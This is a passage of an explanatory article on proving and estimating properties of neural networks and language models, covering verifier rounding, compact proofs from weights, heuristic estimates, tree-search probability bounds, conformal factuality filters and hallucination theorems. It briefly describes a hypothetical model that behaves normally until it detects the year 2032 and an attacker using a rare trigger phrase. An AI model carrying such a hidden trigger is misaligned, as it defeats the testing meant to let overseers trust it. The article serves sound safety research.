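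With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table for beginnings and endings of at most two tokens would have 10 billion rows and 10 billion columns. The theorem covers only a single attention layer, and its error bound for individual strings holds only up to a chosen length. Agarwal and colleagues have not applied the method to a real transformer, and they expect any similar approach to face a trade-off between accuracy and the computing resources it needs.

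### Proofs over real numbers

Most verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but chips round, so a property that has been proved can still fail on a chip. For example, a verifier could correctly prove that 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 is below 1.005, although a chip using BF16 can get 1.0078. The verifier also rounds in its own calculations. Unless it always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, the region it computes may miss some possible outputs. Szász and colleagues showed that rounding is a practical problem by building networks that misled every verifier they tested.

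A verifier can account for the chip's rounding by widening the region after each operation to include every result the hardware might produce, whatever the order of addition. It can also prove a property with enough margin to absorb the total rounding error, but for trained transformers the worst-case rounding bounds are far too large for this to help.

Rounding even makes it difficult to decide which tool is right in the VNN-COMP competition. The competition used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property, another could find a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers compute its output with one fixed version of the software. If that output misses the required range by no more than 0.0001,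 the tool still gets its points, but the result can't be used against a tool that reported a proof. The organisers call this rule a compromise because their reference software rounds too.

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof with its verdict. A separate, simpler program could then check the proof, so users wouldn't have to trust the verifier.

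### Stable answers and right answers

A stable label can still be wrong, and the two small image transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

For images, researchers can combine such proofs with labels from people. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and whose labels a verifier proves stable. One of the competition's image classifiers, which isn't a transformer, has an accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% for changes of up to 2/255. This measure relies on the assumption, which seems safe, that such small changes never turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. But the result holds only around the test images.

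Bound propagation can prove more than stability if someone specifies the rule that the network should follow. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, has ten such rules, which relate the advice to the positions and movements of two aircraft. The three best tools in the competition solved all 186 problems based on these rules, and found that the rule holds in 139 and fails in 47.

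The rule for addition is even easier to write down, but dividing the inputs into boxes doesn't help much. A box saves work only if many inputs in it share the same correct answer, as with slightly altered photos of one cat. Prompts that differ by one digit usually have different sums, and most points between the embeddings of "582" and "583" don't represent any number. If every box contains only one prompt, checking the boxes saves no work over running the prompts one by one. A shorter proof would have to group the prompts to match how the network adds, for example by which digits produce a carry.

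## Can a model's accuracy be proved from its weights?

Suppose a network added five-digit numbers one column at a time. Each column has 100 possible pairs of digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1, so 200 cases cover one column and 1,000 cover all five. Checking these cases could replace running all 10 billion possible prompts. But someone would first have to show from the weights that the network works column by column, or that its departures from this method are too small to change an answer.

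Proofs like this depend on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network's weights carry out. They don't have to show that the network is always right. The usual aim is a number b for which

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

at a lower cost than running every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers. Each of their proofs has two parts. One is a program that reads the weights and outputs b. The other is a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights, b never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is short, so the length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the program's run.

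Two trivial programs compute a valid lower bound on a model's accuracy. One outputs 0 without reading the weights, which is sound but useless. The other runs the network on every input and outputs the exact accuracy. For a language model, this brute-force method is infeasible even with short prompts, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts.

### The largest of four numbers

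Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward part. The 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million) are few enough to run them all and compare the proofs with the models' actual accuracy. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

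All the models use much the same method. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, so each number gets about 3.4 times the share of attention of the number just below it. The head then copies what it attends to into the output scores. For the input 12, 50, 49, 7, the shares are about 77% for 50, 23% for 49 and almost nothing for the rest, so 50 gets the highest output score. Its share would still be 53% if the other three numbers were all 49. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

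This structure allows a shortcut. On the input 12, 31, 50, 7, the model is right if the correct answer, 50, scores higher than every wrong answer. Multiplying the difference between 50's score and a wrong answer's score by the softmax denominator keeps its sign and turns it into a sum with one term for each number in the input. The sum for 12, 31, 50, 7 is therefore the average of the sums for 12, 12, 50, 7 and 31, 31, 50, 7, so if the model is right on both of those inputs, it is also right on the original. The order of the numbers also has a small effect, so the proof assumes the worst order.

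The program therefore only has to check inputs that consist of the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose these three, and the checks can share most of their calculations. This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. That figure is a few percentage points below the model's actual accuracy because the program counts an input as wrong whenever any simplified version of that input fails the check.

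Still shorter proofs can't go through all the combinations of three numbers. They have to assume the worst about each part of the network separately, which can greatly underestimate the right answer's lead. Suppose one part adds 1 + y to the lead and another adds −y, give or take 0.1, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The lead is always at least 0.9, but the separate minimums are 1 and −10.1, which add up to −9.1, so the program would count the input as wrong. Interval arithmetic has the same problem with x − x. If the researchers know that the second part is mostly −y, they can move that −y into the first part before taking minimums. The minimums are then 1 and −0.1, which add up to 0.9.

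| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without moving averages between parts | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues tested 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. They also required more knowledge of the mechanism. The researchers measured this knowledge by counting the free values still needed to describe a model's behaviour after accepting the structure that the proof relies on, so fewer free values mean more knowledge. Brute force leaves about a billion values free, and the proofs in the last two rows leave about 8,000.

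For proofs of the same length, models that fitted the explanation more closely tended to have better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to judge explanations of networks, because a good explanation should give a short proof and a tight bound.

For longer lists, calculating with probabilities instead of going through cases can help. *Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers* takes each possible largest number M, bounds the probability that any given wrong number scores higher than M, and adds up these probabilities. The result is still a proof because the randomness is in the choice of inputs.

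### Structureless noise

The attention scores in these models form a table with 64 rows, one for each possible last number, and 64 columns, one for each number the head might attend to. If the explanation were exact, all the rows would be the same rising sequence. This is nearly true, as the table's main component is about 620 times as large as the next one.

The table is a product of smaller matrices, including the embedding, query and key matrices. A proof could save work by simplifying each matrix separately instead of multiplying them all out. Each simplification leaves a small remainder with no visible pattern. In the trained models these remainders add little error when combined, but nobody has a short explanation of why. A proof therefore has to assume they combine in the worst possible way, which makes the error bound orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy guarantee useless.

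Gross and colleagues call this compounding structureless noise. As with the rounding errors in GPT-2 XL, the worst case is far worse than the typical one, because small errors usually cancel in part. But proving that a particular set of errors cancels may require a program to add them all, which is the work the proof was meant to avoid.

In a one-layer model without a feed-forward part, a program can avoid the problem by multiplying out the matrices, but this makes the proof longer. In a deep network, nonlinear functions separate the matrices, so they can't be multiplied out.

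### Clock arithmetic and permutations

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to a feed-forward part. Their one-layer transformers add modulo 59, which means that sums start again at 0 after 58, so that 40 + 30 = 11. Attention is fixed at equal shares for the two numbers. Earlier researchers had found that such models treat numbers as angles and score each possible answer c roughly by

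cos(k(a + b − c))

where k is a multiple of 2π/59. This is largest when c is the right answer. But nobody had explained how the feed-forward part arrives at it.

Yip and colleagues found that each of its 512 neurons in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle. Together, the rectangles approximate the area under a curve, and a standard integral shows that this area is proportional to the cosine above. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the width of each rectangle limits its error. A program can add up these limits by processing each neuron once, without running the model on any of the 59² = 3,481 inputs.

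For the model they studied most closely, this proved that the error of the approximation is at most 48% to 70% of the typical area, depending on k. The true error is 3% to 5%. Errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and the researchers found no efficient way to account for this. Their bound also covers only the feed-forward part's output, so it does not by itself guarantee any accuracy.

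*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) did prove accuracy, though for networks with one hidden layer rather than transformers. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

Their program uses an explanation of the weights to build an idealised copy of each network. The copy is so symmetrical that a single forward pass shows whether it is right on every input. The program then calculates a bound on how far the real network's scores can be from the copy's. If the copy's lead for the right answer is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right.

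The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and the advantage grows with the number of rearrangements. They guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation, so the proofs had exposed a gap in their understanding. An older explanation of the same networks gave a guarantee of 0% every time, but the program may have assumed worse cases than necessary, which weakens this result as evidence against that explanation.

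People wrote each of these proofs by hand for a single task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck and outlines a more automatic approach. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe a model's internal vectors as combinations of learned features. In principle, one procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. But the approach tracks errors from layer to layer with Lipschitz constants, which usually makes the bounds very loose in deep networks.

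*BlockCert* (2025) applies a similar formula to real language models. It replaces a model's blocks with simpler extracted versions and adds up their errors, each multiplied by the most that later blocks can magnify it. The proof assistant Lean has checked the formula. However, the block errors are measured on a sample of prompts, and the limits on magnification are partly assumed, so the paper does not claim a guarantee that covers every input.

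### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that typical-case estimates might avoid the problem of structureless noise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, now works mainly on such estimates. Its researchers use heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone finds a connection between them.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a program classifies a model's output as catastrophic when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one prompt in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is

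10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Suppose a model produces a particular output only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the output has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Finding it by random sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, whereas roughly estimating the three separate probabilities takes only a few million. But if the conditions always occurred together, the output's probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. A proof would have to rule this out. With a heuristic argument, we can keep the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ until someone finds a reason for the conditions to be connected, such as a neuron that affects all three, and then revise it.

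ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output over a million inputs is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be 0.0001, because nothing in the argument connects the other inputs to those 100, so the estimate for them stays at 0. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects the weights to contain a reason, and the estimate should change once someone adds that reason to the argument.

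### Beating random sampling

Bollig's small network for the larger of two numbers shows how to estimate an average from the weights. It computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When z follows a bell curve with mean 0, ReLU(z) averages about 0.399 times the standard deviation of z. The difference x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of √2, so the first term averages 0.564. The other two terms average 0.399 each and cancel. The average output is therefore 0.564, calculated without any samples. Estimating it by sampling would take nearly 7,000 runs to reduce the typical error to 0.01.

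In deeper networks, the values no longer follow a bell curve after the first layer, and they are correlated with one another. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this by passing a summary of the values from layer to layer. (An MLP is a network made only of feed-forward layers.) The summary contains averages and correlations, and can also include quantities called cumulants, which describe departures from a bell curve. Including more cumulants usually improves the estimate but takes more computation.

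They proved that for networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, their best method needs about 1/n of the computation that sampling needs to reach the same small error, where n is the width of the layers. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, so they tested networks with ReLU. At a width of 256 and with equal computation, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. For eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

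The method did especially well on rare outputs. The researchers used it to estimate how often a value inside a random network exceeds a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. An event with a probability of one in 570,000 will almost certainly not appear in that many samples, so sampling would estimate its probability as 0. The method estimated probabilities of that size with a typical error below 30%.

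Rare outputs matter because they may become more common later. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton's team also tested estimation methods on transformer language models of one to four layers. Methods that searched for inputs likely to cause the rare output worked best. Extrapolating from the network's internal values worked less well but still beat plain sampling.

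So far, the strongest results are for networks with random weights, which don't do anything useful. These results hold on average over many random networks, so they can't guarantee that the estimate for a particular network is close. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported progress in 2025 on two-layer networks in which training sets only the second layer. Wu and colleagues write that their method would not work for the whole of training, because training gives the weights structure. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to improve the estimates, again for random networks.

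### Networks without a short explanation

All this work could fail if trained networks have no short explanation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why noise doesn't build up across layers.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his interpretability team moved to a more pragmatic approach, based on tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

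ARC replies that people don't need to understand the explanation. It could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, provided that an algorithm can use it. Proofs don't need to be readable either. A proof a million times as long as a list of the model's weights would be far too long for anyone to read, but checking it would still take a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts. So if researchers fail to find explanations that people can follow, that is only weak evidence against ones that a computer could use.

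ARC also has a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which states roughly that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its weights, that lets a mechanistic estimate be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The idea is that if a network's behaviour is too regular to be chance, something in its structure must explain it. Nobody has proved the principle. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which the weights have structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

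Even if an explanation exists, it may be impossible to find in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it, and someone could scramble a network in the same way. ARC therefore wants to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. This approach wouldn't help an outsider who has only the weights.

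A further problem is that no formula describes the prompts users write, whereas the inputs in the experiments were evenly distributed or followed a bell curve. ARC accepts that nobody can work out from the weights how often people ask for help with homework, for example, and that someone has to measure this. The problem doesn't arise for a single prompt, because the input is fixed and the only randomness left is in how the software picks tokens, using probabilities that the model computes.

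## What can be guaranteed about a model's answers to a given prompt?

For a single prompt, the natural thing to bound is the total probability of the acceptable responses. Deciding which responses are acceptable takes an oracle, a deterministic test that reads a complete response and reports whether it satisfies the specification. If μ(s) is the probability that the model gives the complete response s, then the probability of an acceptable response is

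P = Σ μ(s), summed over all complete responses s that pass the oracle

If the task is to compute 58264 + 36957 and the oracle accepts only "95221", the sum has a single term, and three forward passes are enough to compute it. But most oracles accept far too many responses to add up one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 32 tokens per response, there are about 10¹⁶⁰ possible responses.

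### Searching the tree of responses

*BEAVER* computes bounds on P without going through every response. It arranges the responses in a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds one token, and the probability of a node is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. One forward pass gives the probabilities of all the branches leaving a node.

The tips of the tree explored so far form the frontier. Suppose someone asks a model for a command that lists the files in a folder, and the oracle rejects any response containing rm, which deletes files. In a simplified version of the paper's own example, the frontier might look like this after a few forward passes:

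| Response so far | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ls -la (complete) | 0.40 | Passed |
| ls (complete) | 0.20 | Passed |
| rm -rf (complete) | 0.10 | Failed |
| echo … | 0.15 | Unresolved |
| Everything else | 0.15 | Unresolved |

The confirmed good responses have a total probability of 0.60, the confirmed bad ones 0.10, and the unexplored ones 0.30. So P must be between 0.60 (if all the unexplored responses are bad) and 0.90 (if they are all good).

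These bounds are sound at every step, because any response the model can give is either a tip or continues exactly one unresolved tip. Expanding a tip replaces it with branches whose probabilities add up to the same amount, so the bounds change only when the oracle tests a complete response. If "echo *" were complete with a probability of 0.12 and passed, the lower bound would rise to 0.72, and if it failed, the upper bound would drop to 0.78. The interval therefore never widens, and the user can stop the search at any time. The proof assumes that the model eventually stops writing, which a length limit ensures.

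The verifier always expands the most probable unresolved tip next, and stops when none has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε. Adding a token never makes a response more probable, so any verifier of this kind has to expand every unresolved tip above ε. This rule expands only those, so no other order reaches the tolerance in fewer forward passes. However, the tolerance applies to each tip separately. In the paper's full example, the search ended after eight forward passes with no unresolved tip above 0.08, but the unresolved tips had a combined probability of 0.33.

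The verifier drops very unlikely tokens to save time and memory. It adds their probability to the upper bound, as if they all led to acceptable responses, so the bounds stay sound.

### Results for short responses

*BEAVER* tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights on three tasks. In the first, the model completes a list of email addresses, and the oracle rejects any of 3,294 real addresses from the archives of the energy company Enron. In the second, the model continues C or C++ code, and a set of rules detects insecure lines. In the third, the model continues a sentence, and a classifier detects toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, with added instructions designed to provoke a violation. The verifier labels a prompt risky if it proves that the probability of a violation is above 10%, safe if it proves that the probability is at most 10%, and open if it can prove neither.

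On toxicity, it found 279 of 300 prompts risky for Llama-3.3-70B and one safe, and left 20 undecided. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, it found 54 risky and 142 safe, and left 104 undecided. On code, it left between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts undecided for each model.

*BEAVER* compares its verifier with one that samples responses at random and adds the exact probability of each new response to the same kind of bounds. The sampling verifier repeats a lot of work because it keeps drawing the same likely responses. On toxicity, *BEAVER* proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, it proved 1.2 times as many with about two thirds of the passes. On email addresses, the two agreed on almost every prompt, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes.

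This comparison slightly understates how quickly sampling can work, because it requires both verifiers to reach certainty. Someone who accepts a tiny chance of error can often recognise a risky prompt much sooner. For example, if the true rate of toxic responses were 10% or less, the probability of seeing 7 or more in a sample of 10 would be below 1 in 100,000. Ten responses of 32 tokens take 320 forward passes, whereas the tree search averaged 538 on toxicity.

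Proving that violations are rare is harder for the tree search, because the unresolved probability has to become very small. For Qwen3-4B on code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of forward passes from 219 to 6,126, but the gap between the bounds only shrank from 0.39 to 0.15. That gap is still too wide to prove that violations have a probability below 1%.

Response length is the main limit on the search. If the most likely token always had a probability of 0.8, the most likely response would have a probability of 0.0008 at 32 tokens and about 10⁻²⁹ at 300 tokens. With a tolerance of 0.001, the search would stop before completing either response. The developers therefore capped responses at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks.

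For models that write a chain of thought, the verifier bounded only the short answer that followed each sampled chain. On toxicity, 301 of the chains sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended in a decision to refuse, but the verifier could prove only one of the answers safe. A model can word a refusal in many ways, and the probability of each wording may fall below the tolerance.

Searching only for bad responses can find much rarer events. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal vectors to guess which branches lead to harmful text, then add up the probabilities of the harmful responses they find. The sum is a lower bound, so it can prove that a model sometimes fails but not that it is safe. Bad guesses waste time but don't make the bound wrong. With about 1,000 generated tokens per experiment, they proved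 that some harmful responses had a probability of at least a few in ten million, when ordinary sampling had found none.

### Keeping only the likely tokens

Probabilistic model checking is an older technique for analysing systems that move at random between states, such as a network that sometimes loses messages. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to text generation. Each state is a piece of text, and each new token moves the system to another state. A standard program computes the probability that a property holds at some point, or at every point, as the text grows. For example, it can compute how likely the text is to contain more male than female words at some point in the next five tokens.

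To keep the number of states manageable, the tool follows only the most likely tokens at each step. It adds tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k. All other tokens lead to a single end state, where the analysis stops.

In one experiment, Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" for five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. The tool found a 3.65% probability that the text would lean male at some point. The analysis covered about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours. But if each step keeps only 80% of the probability, five steps keep

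0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The other 67% of the probability goes to the end state, and some of that text might also lean male, so the true probability of male-leaning text could be anywhere from 3.65% to about 71%. Another experiment covered ten tokens with α = 0.6, a setting at which the analysis can cover less than 1% of the probability.

A result of zero means only that none of the text the tool followed has the property. In a small check on Gemma-2B with two new tokens, raising k from 9 to 32,000 changed the result from 0.004 to 0.005. *BEAVER* also drops unlikely tokens, but includes them in its upper bound. A model checker could do the same by treating the end state as a possible violation, but its bounds would be very wide.

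### Testing without a failure

Sampling works for responses of any length and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. Suppose each response fails with probability p. The probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996. If n is 3,000 trials and none fails, the failure rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which gives a slightly weaker bound of 3.7/n.

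Showing that a model fails less than once in a million responses takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. A model that meets the standard can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is one in two million, it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3 million trials.

The confidence level matters when a company runs many tests. If it tests 20 versions of a model at 95% confidence, and their failure rates all equal the bound, on average one version will pass without a failure. Releasing that version because of its clean record would be a mistake.

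The trials can also be prompts instead of responses. For each task, *BEAVER* drew 300 prompts at random from a larger collection, such as 10,000 combinations of 50 email requests with adversarial instructions. The number of risky prompts in the sample gives a bound on their share of the whole collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the email prompts were risky for each model. On toxicity, the lower bound ranged from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

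In these certificates, the verdict on each prompt is proved, but the claim about the whole collection is a statistical inference from 300 prompts. Prompts without a verdict count as not risky, so the true share of risky prompts may be higher.

### Removing doubtful claims

Conformal methods delete doubtful claims from an answer until the remaining text meets a chosen target, rather than only measuring how often the answer is wrong. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced this approach for answers written in ordinary prose.

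The method uses a set of calibration questions. A model answers each one, and software splits the answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. People then mark the claims true or false. The answer's cutoff is the highest score of any false claim. If three claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and only the second is false, the cutoff is 0.7. Deleting every claim that scores 0.7 or less removes the false claim but also the true one that scored 0.4.

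For n calibration answers and a target of 1 − α, the method sorts the cutoffs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 answers and a target of 90%, this is the 90th. The software then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below that cutoff. The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that all orders of the 100 questions are equally likely. This holds if, for example, the questions are all independent draws from the same source. The new answer's own cutoff is unknown, but it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% probability of ranking from 1st to 90th, in which case the deletions remove every false claim.

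The proof works for any method of scoring claims, even random scoring, but bad scores cause more true claims to be deleted. The guarantee is only an average over questions, so it can hold even if the system does much worse on some topics than on others. It is also an average over calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers at a time, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across sets.

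In a test on short biographies written by GPT-4 (released in 2023), the method raised the share of biographies with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, and kept around half of the claims.

Stricter targets can remove almost everything. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested two models on three sets of questions, using systems that look up documents before answering. Without filtering, between 56% and 76% of the answers were fully supported, meaning that every claim in them had support. With filtering, the results were:

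| | Target 90% | Target 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported answers | 89–91% | 96–97% |
| Claims kept | 20–60% | 4–31% |
| Answers with anything left | 32–78% | 10–51% |

An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claims, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If only 10% of the answers have any claims left, a 95% guarantee holds even when half of those answers contain an unsupported claim.

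*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) reports that, with a target of 95%, only 17% of GPT-6 Luna's answers to one set of questions had any content left, and 89% of those were fully supported. Counting the empty answers as supported raises the figure to about 98%, which is above the target, but a user who received a non-empty answer still had an 11% chance of getting an unsupported claim.

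### When the prompts change

A proof by tree search applies only to one prompt, one set of weights, one oracle and one way of picking tokens. It doesn't carry over if even one word of the prompt changes, and the result may differ. When Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb replaced "player" with words such as "athlete" and "contestant", the probability of male-leaning text changed considerably. An attacker can try many wordings until one works, and covering them all would require a certificate over a set of inputs.

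The verdict also depends on how tokens are picked. *BEAVER*'s main results are for sampling at temperature 1. For Qwen3-4B on code, switching to greedy decoding changed the verdict on 163 of the 300 prompts. Many prompts went from open to safe, because greedy decoding gives only one response. Even with identical settings, two runs disagreed on three to six prompts per task, because the software running the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. The bounds are therefore certain only for the probabilities that the verifier received.

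The oracle also has to stay fixed, and the proof covers only what the oracle detects. If the toxicity classifier misses an insult, the insult counts as acceptable.

A sampling bound holds for the distribution the test prompts came from. Suppose sums with long carries make up 1% of the test, a model gets 10% of them wrong, and it makes no other mistakes. Its failure rate is 0.1% in the test, but 3% for a user who sends long carries 30% of the time. If no prompt is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of c, which is 30 in this example.

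A bound on the failure rate from random tests of ordinary prompts doesn't apply to an attacker, who can choose which prompts to send. If one ordinary prompt in ten million contains a phrase that makes the model fail, 3 million random tests will probably miss it. The resulting bound of one failure in a million would be correct for ordinary users, but someone who knows the phrase could make the model fail every time.

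Conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested them without it by calibrating the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and then applying it to answers from smaller open models. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest on mathematics problems.

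Another test replaced some of the true claims in the answers with plausible false ones. The more claims were replaced, the further the share of fully correct answers fell below the target. Adding false claims to the calibration data helped only if enough were added. When a quarter of the claims in the test were false replacements, matching that share in the calibration data restored the guarantee, but far more answers came out empty. In practice, nobody knows in advance what share to match.

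Even a perfectly calibrated filter can only delete claims, so it can't supply a correct answer that the model never gave. Getting that answer requires a better model, and some researchers argue that no language model can avoid wrong answers altogether.

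## Do theorems show that some wrong answers are unavoidable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the best-known argument that every language model must sometimes be wrong. It defines a hallucination as any output that differs from the one right output, though the word usually means a plausible falsehood.

### A truth that defeats every model

Xu and colleagues treat a model as a function that some program can compute, and the truth as another such function. Their proof uses diagonalisation. Make a list of models and a list of all possible inputs, and let the right answer to input i be anything except what model i outputs. Here is an example in which the outputs are numbers and each right answer is the bold number in its column plus 1:

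| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 7 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **9** | 2 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 9 | **6** |
| Right answer | 5 | 10 | 7 |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once, however long the list is. If the right answer to input i instead differs from the outputs of models 0 to i, then model 5, for example, is wrong on input 5 and every later input, so it makes infinitely many mistakes.

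Training on right answers doesn't prevent these errors. Each stage of a model's training has its own row, and a stage that has learned from j examples is in row j or later. The input it gets wrong therefore always comes after the ones it learned from.

This proof isn't specific to neural networks. If the correct answer is defined as "whatever this pocket calculator shows, plus 1", the calculator is always wrong. But a short program can do ordinary addition without error, and the theorem doesn't rule out a language model that can too. It shows that each model makes mistakes on some task, but that may be a task nobody would ever ask about. The theorem therefore doesn't show that hallucination is unavoidable on any particular task, although Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate it in the real world.

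They also list specific tasks that are too hard for existing models, which take only polynomial time to answer. One is deciding whether statements in Presburger arithmetic are true. These are statements about adding and comparing whole numbers, such as "every number is either twice some number or one more than that". Deciding them can take 2^(2^(cn)) steps for a statement of length n, where c is a constant, so no polynomial-time model can be right about all of them. Other tasks on the list, such as finding numbers in a set that add up to a given total, are too hard only if P ≠ NP.

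### Rare errors and unanswered questions

Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare, so *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) is wrong to infer from the infinite number of mistakes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". For example, a model that fails on every prompt of more than 10,000 words fails on infinitely many prompts, but if only one prompt in a million is that long, these failures affect one answer in a million.

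Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They show that the probability of a wrong answer can get arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. They conclude that models' mistakes in practice come from the data or the algorithm, not from diagonalisation.

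However, their theorem assumes nothing about the truth, not even that it has patterns. Without patterns, a model can learn little about inputs it hasn't seen, so it may need examples of nearly every likely input, which could be far more data than anyone will ever have.

A model can also avoid mistakes by saying "I don't know", and it is never wrong if it says so every time. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong.

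Suppose a system always replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and is never wrong. A variation on the halting argument shows that it can't answer some questions that have definite answers. Someone could write a program P that takes a program's code and queries the system on whether that program outputs "yes" when run on its own code. P outputs "no" if the system replies "yes", and outputs "yes" otherwise. Now run P on its own code. If the system replies "yes" about P, then P outputs "no", and if it replies "no", P outputs "yes". Both replies would be wrong, so the system has to say "I don't know". P then outputs "yes", so the correct answer was "yes", but the system couldn't give it.

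Imamura applies a classical result of this type to mathematics. Under standard conditions on a set of axioms, a program that always replies and is never wrong must abstain on some statements that the axioms prove or disprove. A program could search through all possible proofs, but the search would never end for statements that the axioms leave open. The limit doesn't apply to Presburger arithmetic, where a program with enough time can settle every statement. The theorem doesn't establish how often a system would have to abstain on the questions people ask.

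### Facts that appear only once

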